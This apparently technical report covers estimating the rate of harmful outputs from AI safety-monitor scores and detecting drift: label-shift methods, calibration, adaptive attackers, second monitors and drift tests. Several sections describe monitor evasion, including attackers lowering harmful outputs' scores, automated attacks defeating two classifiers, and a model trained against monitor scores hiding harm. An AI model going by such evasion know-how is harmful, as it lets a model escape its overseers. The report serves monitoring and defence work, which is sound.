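The solution **w** gives the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. The method requires label shift, labelled examples of every class that occurs in live traffic, and an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the detection rate differs from the false-positive rate, and the method reduces to the two-class formula. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the matrix records the classifier's actual errors.

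### Using all the scores

A flag rate counts an output just above the threshold the same as one with a score of 0.999. Forman's mixture model uses the whole range of scores to estimate the share of harmful outputs. It takes the score distribution for each class in the labelled data and finds the mix of the two that best fits the live scores. Forman tested it on 21 text-classification tasks. With ten positive training examples and a true share of 20%, the mixture model's estimate was close to 20%, while the adjusted count was too low.

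Saerens and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for problems in which some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It looks for the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable:

1. Take the base rate of the audit data as the first estimate.
2. Correct every live score to the current estimate, using the formula for new odds.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.
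4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The first average is the same sum that Forman rejects, but further rounds remove the influence of the old base rate. With the two-score monitor above, the estimate falls from 10% to 3.1% after one round and 1.4% after two, then settles at 0.1%, the same answer as the two-class formula.

However, EM approaches the true rate slowly. Its estimate is still 0.48% after five rounds, 0.15% after 20 and 0.11% after 40. Five rounds were always enough in Saerens and colleagues' first experiment, where class shares ranged from 10% to 90%, but an operator who stopped after five rounds here would report almost five times the true rate of harm. Running more rounds takes little compute. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that the function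 EM maximises is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a lower local maximum, and standard optimisation software can find the same answer.

In the same experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000. When one class made up 10% of the test set, EM's estimates of its share averaged 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the confusion-matrix method. Correcting the network's outputs with EM's estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. On three medical datasets where the true share was 20%, EM's estimate was closer on two and the confusion-matrix method's was closer on the third.

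An error of 4.7 percentage points is tolerable if the true share is 10%, but it is 47 times a true share of 0.1%. The errors pulled the estimates towards 50%, which Saerens and colleagues attribute to a bias in the network, which was trained on equal numbers of each class. EM treats the scores as accurate probabilities, so they must be well calibrated before it is applied.

### Calibration before estimation

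Alexandari and colleagues tested how much calibration matters. A common way to calibrate a neural network is temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a single number to make the probabilities more or less extreme. They found that temperature scaling can leave some classes with average probabilities that are too high or too low. Their bias-corrected version adds a separate constant for each class. With two classes, this means fitting the earlier calibration regression with both a slope and an intercept.

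The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under the most severe shift tested, with samples of 8,000. Each figure is the median squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old class shares, multiplied by 1,000. The last column shows a variant of black-box shift estimation that limits extreme estimates.

| Calibration | EM | Black-box shift estimation | Regularised variant |
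|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Without calibration, EM had more than eight times the error of either alternative, but with bias correction it had less than a quarter of their error. Temperature scaling alone barely helped, so operators who calibrate only how extreme the scores are may still get large errors.

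Alexandari and colleagues also changed EM's starting point. Saerens and colleagues use the share of positive labels in the training data as the old base rate, while Alexandari and colleagues use the average calibrated score on held-out labelled data. If 10% of the audit data were harmful but the average score was 12%, EM with the label share would estimate a rise in harm even if nothing had changed. They prove that when nothing has shifted, EM returns the old base rate only if that rate equals the average score. For a two-class monitor, fitting the intercept makes the average score equal the label share on the data used for the fit.

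Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explain why EM does better once the scores are calibrated. They show that EM finds the true shares, given enough data, if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix has an inverse. They split EM's error into a part due to the limited number of live outputs, which shrinks as more arrive, and a part due to miscalibration, which more data doesn't reduce. Miscalibration is therefore likely to matter more for a service with millions of outputs a week.

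Black-box shift estimation loses accuracy because a confusion matrix ignores score differences among outputs with the same predicted class. Garg and colleagues found that the maximum-likelihood method, when given the full scores, had a mean squared error between a tenth and a half of the alternatives'. This advantage disappeared when they grouped the outputs by predicted class instead.

A newer method, from *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), updates the base rate one output at a time. It first accepts the classifier's most confident predictions and counts how many fall into each class. It then goes through the remaining outputs from most to least confident. For each one, it corrects the probabilities using the current count, chooses the most likely class and adds it to the count. Finally, it corrects every prediction again using the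 resulting shares and recounts the classes.

On CIFAR-10 with the most severe shift, 2,500 labelled examples and bias-corrected calibration, the incremental method had a squared error of 2.07, compared with 3.16 for EM and 4.66 for the regularised confusion-matrix method. Without calibration, the incremental method's error was 12.62, and the confusion-matrix method had the lowest error, 5.27. These figures are on the same scale as the table but are not directly comparable with it, because Zhang, Batista and Kanhere did not use the same samples as Alexandari and colleagues.

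The incremental method seems a poor fit for rare harm because it counts an output as harmful only if harm is the most likely class. With the two-score monitor, the confident group would contain only unflagged outputs, and the starting share of harm would be zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a prior of zero, so the method would report no harm. A monitor with more varied scores might avoid this if it gave some harmful outputs very high scores, but the method would still tend to miss the doubtful ones.

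Zhang, Batista and Kanhere also found that, under the most severe shift, using the estimated shares to correct a classifier slightly raised accuracy but markedly lowered average recall, the detection rate averaged over all classes. When a class becomes rare, the correction lowers its probabilities, so it ranks as the most likely class for fewer of its members. Similarly, if the base rate of harm fell, a corrected monitor with a fixed probability threshold would flag fewer outputs and miss a larger share of the harmful ones. Operators should expect this, though it may be the right trade-off between missed harm and false alarms.

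### Why the estimate fails when harm is rare

Most of these tests involve classes that are far more common than harmful outputs are on a typical AI service. Forman's test sets had at least 5% positives. Garg and colleagues tested a class that made up 1% of the data, but the data was simulated and they knew the true probabilities.

In the worked example, a service with 1,000 harmful outputs a week has a flag rate of 1.079%, only 0.079 percentage points higher than a service with none. If the false-positive rate drifts from 1% to 1.2%, the flag rate rises to 1.279%. An operator who still uses 1% in the formula gets a base rate of 0.35% instead of 0.1%, and would believe that harm had more than tripled. The drift adds about 2,000 false flags a week, which makes the formula overestimate the number of harmful outputs by about 2,500. This drift is small compared with those that Tehabsim and colleagues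 measured on real prompts.

An error in the other direction can hide harm. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.9%, the formula gives a harmful share of −0.03%. Forman's version replaces negative estimates with zero, so the operator would see an estimate of zero for a week with 1,000 harmful outputs.

Errors in the detection rate affect the estimate much less. If the true detection rate were 70% instead of 80%, the formula would give 0.087%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a study of how statisticians estimate disease prevalence, treats the detection rate as known in some of its experiments because the false-positive rate is what limits accuracy at low prevalence.

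Even without drift, the operator has to measure the false-positive rate on a limited sample. To estimate a base rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 20%, or 0.02 percentage points, the operator needs a standard error of about 0.016 percentage points for the false-positive rate. The required number of verified harmless outputs is

n = f(1 − f) / (standard error)² = 0.0099 / 0.000158² ≈ 400,000

This leaves out the uncertainty in the detection rate and the flag rate. In one week of a million outputs, chance variation in the number of flags would by itself give the estimate a standard error of 13%.

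Auditing a random sample of live traffic would take far less reviewer time. For the same standard error of 20%, the operator would need about 25,000 audits and would expect to find about 25 harmful outputs. At ten minutes each, the audits would take about 4,200 hours, or a little over two weeks for the 45 reviewers in the example. Random audits also don't assume label shift, so they measure the current base rate even if both classes' scores have changed.

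Lipton and colleagues' error bound also depends heavily on how common each class is. With n labelled and m unlabelled outputs and k classes, the squared error in the estimated ratios is, with high probability, at most

(C/σ²) × (‖**w**‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where C is a constant and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes. It is zero if the classifier can't tell two classes apart. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is no larger than the share of the rarest class in the labelled data. With 0.1% harmful outputs, 1/σ² is at least a million. The bound applies only if n is greater than 80 log(n)/σ², which for a perfect classifier means about 1.7 billion labelled outputs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the calculation above shows that much smaller samples can be enough. Still, it gives an operator with rare harm no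 practical assurance.

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails completely if the monitor flags nothing, because there is no signal to scale up. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that automatically judged conversations with transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. When a judge like this reports a failure rate of 0%, the true rate could be almost anything, and the operator needs human labels to find out.

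Operators should report the uncertainty along with the estimate, whatever method they use. AuAu does so with a joint bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the new results and the labelled data behind the error rates, then recalculates the estimate each time. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) treats the class shares and the error rates as unknown quantities in one statistical model. This method gives a range of plausible base rates, none of them negative. With only 10,000 verified harmless outputs, such a range for the worked example would run from almost zero to more than three times the true rate, wide enough to show an operator that the estimate is unreliable.

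### Stricter thresholds and full scores

The operator doesn't have to estimate the base rate at the threshold used for audits. A stricter threshold catches fewer harmful outputs but can exclude nearly all harmless ones, and for this purpose that is often a good trade. The ratio of verified harmless outputs to random audits, for the same standard error, is roughly

f / (π × d²)

In the worked example, the ratio is about 16. The formula needs fewer labels than random audits only if the false-positive rate is below the base rate times the square of the detection rate. At a base rate of 10%, the monitor in the example meets this condition, since its false-positive rate of 1% is well below 6.4%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.064%, and lower still if the stricter threshold needed to reach it also reduced the detection rate.

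The next table assumes that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of the same width. The last column gives the estimated base rate after the harmless scores rise slightly, by the same amount in each row, which raises the false-positive rate at the original threshold from 1% to 1.2%. The true base rate remains 0.1%.

| False-positive rate before drift | Detection rate | Verified harmless outputs for a 20% standard error | Estimate after drift |
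|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 400,000 | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 89,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.01% | 29% | 29,000 | 0.11% |

The strictest threshold needs about as many labels as random audits and is much less sensitive to this kind of drift, but its detection rate is harder to measure. With 200 labelled harmful outputs, the standard error of the detection rate would be about 4% of its value at the original threshold and 11% at the strictest one. The detection rate could also change abruptly if attackers adopted a method whose outputs scored just below the threshold, as those of one family of jailbreaks did in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests.

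Another option is to combine estimates from several thresholds. Forman's patent *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class* (2009) describes calculating the adjusted count at many thresholds, discarding those where the detection rate and false-positive rate are too close together, and taking the median or average of the rest. This protects against a bad estimate at any one threshold. When harm is rare, however, the minimum gap between the two rates needs to be chosen carefully. A minimum of 30 percentage points would discard the strictest threshold in the table, which is the best of the three.

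Methods that use full scores, such as EM, don't need a threshold. If the operator knew both bell curves exactly, a million scores from one week would give an estimate with a standard error of about 6%, less than half that of an estimate from the flag rate at the original threshold. After the same drift, EM would estimate a base rate of about 0.16%. It does better than the original threshold because the highest scores, which harmless outputs rarely reach, influence its estimate most.

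The operator has to learn from audit data how often harmless outputs receive high scores. Full scores are worth using if the audit data contain enough high-scoring outputs, both harmful and harmless, to calibrate that range. Otherwise, expectation maximization (EM) extrapolates in the score range that matters most.

Neither approach helps if new harmless outputs have the same scores as harmful ones. If a security company began using the service for legitimate work, and 500 of its requests a week scored like real attacks, every method in this section that doesn't use new labels would estimate the base rate at about 0.15%. Only an audit could show that the requests were harmless.

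An operator who already audits flagged outputs can estimate the number of harmful outputs without the false-positive rate. Reviewers count the true flags, and the operator divides that number by the detection rate. In the worked example, 800 true flags divided by 0.8 gives 1,000 harmful outputs. Auditing a random sample of about 310 flags would give a standard error of 20%, which would take 25,000 audits of random traffic. Extra false flags would also no longer be counted as harm.

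This estimate depends on the detection rate staying the same, and the operator's own enforcement can change it. In the example, half of the harmful outputs might come from careless users, whom the monitor catches 95% of the time, and half from careful users, whom it catches 65% of the time. If the operator bans all the careless users, the base rate falls to 0.05% and the detection rate to 65%. Reviewers then find 325 true flags, and dividing by the old detection rate of 80% gives a base rate of 0.041%. This modest error makes the enforcement look more successful than it was.

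## What happens when those being monitored adapt?

When people learn what a monitor flags, their harmful outputs start to get lower scores. More harm then gets through, but the monitor appears to be succeeding because the review queue is slightly shorter and contains less harm. An operator can't distinguish this from a real fall in harm using unlabelled scores alone. Researchers have worked out conditions under which the cycle of adaptation between users and monitor stabilizes, but AI services are unlikely to meet them. An operator can slow the adaptation or make it easier to notice, but measuring it requires auditing outputs that the monitor did not flag.

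### Harmful outputs at lower scores

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three characteristics of adversarial drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it makes that classifier perform worse. The table shows the worked example with only the detection rate changed, from 80% to 20%.

| | Before | After |
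|---|---|---|
| True flags | 800 | 200 |
| False flags | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Audits | 10,790 | 10,190 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Harmful outputs missed | 200 | 800 |
| Harmful share of unflagged outputs | 0.020% | 0.081% |

The queue is only 6% shorter, and a fall in the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.94% would shorten it by the same amount. If the operator assumes label shift, the base-rate formula gives (0.01019 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 0.024%, so harm seems to have fallen by three-quarters. Dividing the 200 confirmed flags by the old detection rate gives 0.025%. The two estimates agree because they use the same old detection rate, and both are too low by a factor of four.

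Correcting the scores to the new estimate makes them less accurate for unflagged outputs, which nobody reviews. The corrected scores predict that 1.9% of flagged outputs are harmful, and reviewers find 2.0%, so the monitor seems well calibrated. Among unflagged outputs, the corrected scores predict that 0.005% are harmful, but the true share is about 17 times as high.

The cost rule is also misleading. At $10 an audit, each catch now costs about $510, slightly more than the $500 of harm it averts. An operator who looked only at the queue would therefore have a reason to audit less, even though missed harm had quadrupled that week.

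Lowering the threshold can restore the detection rate, but it also flags many more harmless cases. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of the same width, returning to a detection rate of 80% would raise the false-positive rate to 26%, or about 260,000 false flags a week.

### Why unlabelled scores can't settle the question

Even if the operator knows the false-positive rate is exactly 1%, many combinations of base rate and detection rate give the same number of flags.

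| Base rate | Detection rate | Flags | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024% | 80% | 10,190 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 10,190 | 800 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 10,190 | 9,710 |

Using the full range of scores only partly helps. If the operator knew exactly how harmless outputs score, any excess of high scores would have to come from harmful outputs. That would set a minimum for the base rate but no maximum, because any number of harmful outputs could score the same as harmless ones. If the harmless scores can change too, even the minimum disappears. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) shows that when both classes can shift freely, any base rate below the true one can also fit the unlabelled data.

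Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, we can work out its accuracy on new data only if what we know about the shift determines the probability of each label for every input. In their example, the data come from two overlapping bell curves whose proportions change, and the same unlabelled data imply one error rate under label shift and another under covariate shift. Their method, which estimates accuracy from the share of confident predictions, was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on image and text datasets, but they point out that it must fail on some shifts. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds a similar limit for guarantees that cover each class separately, which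 an operator would need to promise a minimum detection rate.

Some progress is possible if only the harmful class changes. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) makes this assumption and tests its methods on spam from two email collections. One method did best in every test, even though the ordinary emails in the two collections also differed. But there is much less room for error when harm is rare. In the worked example, the evasion changes the flag rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so any change in the harmless scores would have to move the flag rate by less than that.

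### Attack and defence as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's designer. The spammer alters a message if getting it past the filter is worth the effort of the easiest change that would work. For each possible message, the designer works out which spam messages the spammer would change into it, and adds their probabilities to the probability that spam takes that form. The share of spam and the distribution of legitimate messages stay fixed.

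The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards, while a second filter, designed to account for the changes, missed 93. When the spammer had fewer possible changes to choose from, the ordinary filter missed 408 after adaptation and the second missed 164. The second filter wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message in these tests.

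These results assume that each side knows the other's costs. They also assume that the spammer knows the whole filter but thinks its designer expects no response, and that the designer correctly expects the spammer to respond in the best possible way. An AI company knows much less about the people evading its monitor, and those people may respond badly or unpredictably.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists if every change to a message is either equally hard to make or impossible, but finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message. When they let the spammer and the filter take turns, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels instead of settling, because signals that the spammer had exploited in one round lost their value in the next and regained it once the spammer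 stopped using them.

### When each new fit changes the traffic

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop in general. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. A stable monitor would not need refitting, because it would already fit the traffic after attackers had responded to it.

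Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss, the measure of error that training minimises, is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- The slope of the loss changes smoothly, at a rate of at most β, as the model or the data change.
- The data react weakly enough to the model. If ε is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the model's parameters, then ε must be less than γ/β.

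Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If any of the conditions fails, refitting may never converge. In one example, an event happens exactly when the model gives it a probability below one half, so refitting alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. Attackers who used a method only while the monitor ignored it could cause the same cycle.

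Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who changed their details to get better credit scores. The scoring model stopped changing within a few rounds of refitting when the details were hard to change, but kept changing when they were easy to change.

A safety monitor is unlikely to meet the theory's conditions. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework in terms of the network's predictions. A more serious problem is that the theory assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. Attackers learn and share what they find, so redeploying last year's monitor would not bring back last year's traffic.

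A stable monitor can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which refitting converges to the worst possible model. Something similar could happen to a monitor if harmful outputs came to have exactly the same scores as harmless ones. Recalibration would then set every score to the base rate. These scores would be calibrated but useless for choosing which outputs to audit, and further refitting would not change them.

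### People, models and new kinds of harm

Human attackers respond to what they can observe, such as a refusal or a ban. Success also attracts more attempts. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that online fraudsters who find a loophole place many more orders, and that changes in the base rate often happen together with changes within each class. The queue's precision can then stay the same while the monitor misses far more harm, as in the earlier example of a doubled base rate.

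Automation can make attackers faster. Anthropic (2026) compared an automated testing system with human testers who competed for prizes to find weaknesses in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human result in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the competitions took weeks to months.

An AI model can also adapt if its developer trains it to get low monitor scores. This training might make its outputs less harmful, or it might only make the harm harder to detect. The scores of harmless outputs may change too, because the same model produces them, and all these changes happen at once when the model is released. The operator knows the release date, though, and can audit samples from before and after it.

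*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) treats this case as a game in which a monitor reads responses one by one and stops the deployment when it has enough evidence. The model's best strategy is to shift its behaviour towards its goal while limiting the statistical distance from a reference model. The monitor's best strategy is to test how likely the responses are under the altered model compared with the reference model. This test requires knowing what the altered behaviour looks like, which an operator may not know.

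New kinds of harm can cause similar errors without anyone trying to evade the monitor. If the audit data contain no examples of a new harm, the operator doesn't know how often the monitor detects it. If a new kind of misuse produced 500 outputs a week and the monitor detected 5% of them, it would flag 25 and miss 475. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) studies when unlabelled data can be used to estimate the size of a new class. One requirement is a range of inputs in which the new class never appears. An operator would have to assume that such a range exists, because unlabelled scores can't confirm it.

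### Delaying or hiding enforcement

An operator can make adaptation harder by giving attackers less information. For example, it might record flags silently and ban accounts in batches weeks later, so that users can't tell which outputs triggered the flags. This helps preserve the old score distribution, and therefore the detection rate and calibration.

Delaying the response leaves the operator knowing about harm without yet acting on it. With a four-week delay, about 3,200 detected harmful outputs would be awaiting a response at any time. That may be acceptable for spam, but not for help with a weapon. Delay doesn't suit monitors that block outputs, because a refusal is visible immediately. It also doesn't help with a model whose training used the monitor's scores directly.

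Another option is to make enforcement unpredictable, for example by varying the threshold at random. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that many security games have an equilibrium in which the defender randomises. A random threshold is harder for an attacker to learn, but outputs that score below its whole range will still go unflagged.

### A second monitor

Sethi and Kantardzic propose a hidden second monitor. They divide the informative features of the data between two classifiers, and users see only the first one's decisions. The second may still flag an attacker who learns to evade the first, so a rise in disagreement between the two raises an alarm. The operator then labels a batch of examples and, if accuracy has fallen, retrains both classifiers.

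The tests used four simulated data streams in which half the examples were malicious. Without any response to the attack, average accuracy was 69% to 74%. The hidden classifier raised this to 85% to 97% using labels for at most 5% of the data, while labelling everything gave 94% to 98%. A detector that tracked only uncertain predictions missed the attack on all four streams.

The alarm is much weaker when harm is rare. Suppose a second monitor also has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the two make errors independently. If the first monitor's detection rate falls to 20%, weekly disagreements rise by only 1.8%, from 20,100 to 20,460. If half of all outputs were harmful, the same drop would roughly double the share of outputs on which the monitors disagree, from 17% to 35%.

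Disagreement between the monitors is more useful for choosing which outputs to audit. Among outputs that only the second monitor flags, the harmful share would rise from 1.6% to 6.1%. Reviewers would almost certainly notice the increase in a random sample of 1,000 of these outputs, which would contain about 61 harmful ones instead of 16.

All of this depends on the evasion not working against the second monitor. If both detection rates fell to 20%, with errors still independent, the monitors would still disagree on 320 harmful outputs, and auditors reviewing the disagreements would find the usual amount of harm. But the number of harmful outputs that both monitors missed would rise from 40 to 640.

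Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested 49 inputs that a safety classifier scored as safe after an automated attack. Disagreement with a second classifier, Llama Guard, exposed 37. In a related test, an alarm based only on the attacked classifier's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs. But Leong set the disagreement alarm at a level that 5% of clean inputs exceed, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a week in the worked example. When the attack took a second classifier into account, both classifiers gave safe scores to 11 of 20 prompts. Adding monitors and acting on any alarm catches more attacks but also increases false alarms.

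Monitors tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody deliberately attacks both. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so together the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Agreement between two monitors from one company, such as Anthropic's self-assessment and the stronger classifier it uses as a reference, is therefore weak evidence that neither has a blind spot.

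### Refitting more often

Frequent refitting updates a monitor on the attacks that appear in its labels. If those labels come only from the queue, they include the 200 harmful outputs that still score high and none of the 800 that don't. Recalibration would then correct the high scores and leave the low ones wrong, and retraining would mostly use examples of attacks the monitor already catches.

The average detection rate also depends on how quickly attackers adapt compared with how often the monitor is retrained. Suppose that retraining restores the detection rate to 80% every Monday, and that it stays there for two days until attackers adapt and it drops to 20%. The average over the week is 37%. If attackers needed a month to adapt, weekly retraining would keep the rate at 80%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that each round of retraining works completely and that labels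 for the new attacks are available immediately.

Malware detection has had similar difficulties. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), earlier work found that neither training a new model nor updating the old one works well when labels are scarce. It adds that existing methods for adapting to drift don't consider whether an adversary can evade the updated model.

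Keeping old data can prevent cycles. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that using data from earlier rounds lets refitting converge on a broader class of problems. In Perdomo and colleagues' alternating example, fitting to all past rounds gives predictions of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, which approach one half. For a monitor, keeping old data would stop attackers from returning to an old method as soon as it disappeared from the latest data. But a large store of old examples can outweigh the few labels for a new attack.

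### Auditing at random

Attackers can't avoid random audits by scoring low, and the audits can reveal new kinds of harm that reviewers recognise. Of the 25 or so harmful outputs in a random sample of 25,000, the monitor would fail to flag about 5 before the drift and about 20 afterwards. This would show the operator that the monitor was catching fewer harmful outputs even though the amount of harm had not fallen.

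Small samples are much less informative. In a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs, reviewers would have a 45% chance of finding no harm even after the drift. Sampling some scores more heavily than others can reduce the amount of review needed, but only if every output still has some chance of being selected.

Random audits also rely on reviewers recognizing the harm. If attackers split a harmful task into many requests that each look innocent, reviewers who read single outputs will label them harmless, and the estimated base rate will be too low no matter how large the sample.

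## Can drift be noticed before audit results arrive?

An operator can notice some drift before any audit results arrive by comparing the scores of live traffic with those of the audit data. This works well for benign drift, which changes the scores of many outputs, but much less well for drift in harmful outputs, which are too rare to shift the overall distribution. The operator also can't tell from this comparison alone what caused a change. Tests that use audit labels as they arrive can detect drift surprisingly quickly, but they cover only the outputs that people audit.

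### Comparing new scores with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of scores. For every possible score s, it takes the share of each sample at or below s, written F(s). The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over s of |F_live(s) − F_reference(s)|

The operator recalculates D over a sliding window of the latest outputs from live traffic. With two samples of 1,000 independent scores, D exceeds about 0.06 by chance in 5% of comparisons.

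Suppose that harmless scores in the worked example follow a bell curve and all rise by enough to double the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. D would be about 0.11, and the KS test would almost always detect the change in a window of 1,000 outputs. If attackers instead cut the detection rate from 80% to 20%, the true gap would be less than 0.001, because only one output in a thousand is harmful. Even with two samples of a million outputs, D has to exceed about 0.002 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test would probably not detect this attack, which quadruples the amount of missed harm.

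Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), because a borrower may take a year to default and they want an earlier warning. The analyst divides scores into groups and compares each group's old share, q, with its new share, P:

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P/q)

According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), a common rule of thumb is that a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the upper cut-off as 0.2.

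These cut-offs are too lax for a review queue. For two bell curves of the same width, the PSI is roughly the square of the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. A shift of only 0.27 standard deviations doubles the false-positive rate and nearly doubles the queue, but it gives a PSI of about 0.07, which the bank's rule treats as little change.

Formal tests can have the opposite problem of flagging trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which would count as strong evidence of instability. They also discuss a measure that compares the largest relative change in any group with a tolerance the user chooses. This suits a monitor better. If flagged outputs form one group, the doubled false-positive rate increases that group's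 share by 93%.

Harmless changes in traffic can be large and regular. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, trained classifiers to tell which of two days a card payment came from. The more often a classifier succeeded, the more the two days differed. Across 92 days of Belgian shop payments, the days fell into four groups that closely matched working days, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays together, and school holidays. An operator checking for drift should likewise compare Sundays with other Sundays, because comparing them with working days could trigger a false alarm every weekend.

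New content can also leave the scores unchanged. Kernel tests look for it in the monitor's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text inside the model. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities:

MMD² = average within reference + average within live − 2 × average between them

If the two samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To set the alarm level, the analyst repeatedly splits the reference outputs into two random groups and records how large the result gets by chance.

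### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong tested a sliding-window KS alarm on two small classifiers based on the language model DeBERTa and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other collections: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, real jailbreaks, and requests with a suffix from an automated attack. Leong tested each classifier on each collection with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 outputs, for a total of 800 combinations.

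The alarm eventually sounded in all 800 streams. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm. This happened in 694 cases (86.8%), and the other 106 were false alarms. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 outputs.

An operator shouldn't expect such quick results, because the base rate of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100%, which is far easier to detect than any change in the worked example. The experiment also measured whether the alarm detected a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In the collection of long texts, the software cut each text off after 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless filler. The alarm still went off for streams from that collection.

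Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, the KS alarm detected at least 80% of changes only when that share reached 20%. Two methods that accumulate small deviations, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) and a weighted moving average, achieved this detection rate at a 4% share, after a little over 900 outputs. That share is still forty times the base rate in the worked example.

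Variety in harmless traffic also set off the alarm. Leong set the alarm level on one kind of harmless prompt, then applied it to a mix that included general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the level on a sample of the mix brought the rate down to 2.6%. The mix left out prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, so unfiltered traffic might be harder still. The evidence on CUSUM is contradictory. Its false-alarm rate was 100% in one run on mixed traffic and 6.6% in another.

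On a smaller set of 120 streams, an MMD test on embeddings detected every change in its first full window. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10% across the four classifiers, but each rate was measured on only 30 drift-free windows.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If an operator runs an independent test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%, even if nothing changes. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran a sliding-window KS detector with its default settings on simulated streams of 2,500 observations without drift. The detector raised an alarm in 97% of them.

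The operator could divide the 5% among all the planned tests, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this makes the tests much less sensitive. Leong instead set the alarm level using simulated streams without drift, which controls false alarms only over the length of stream simulated.

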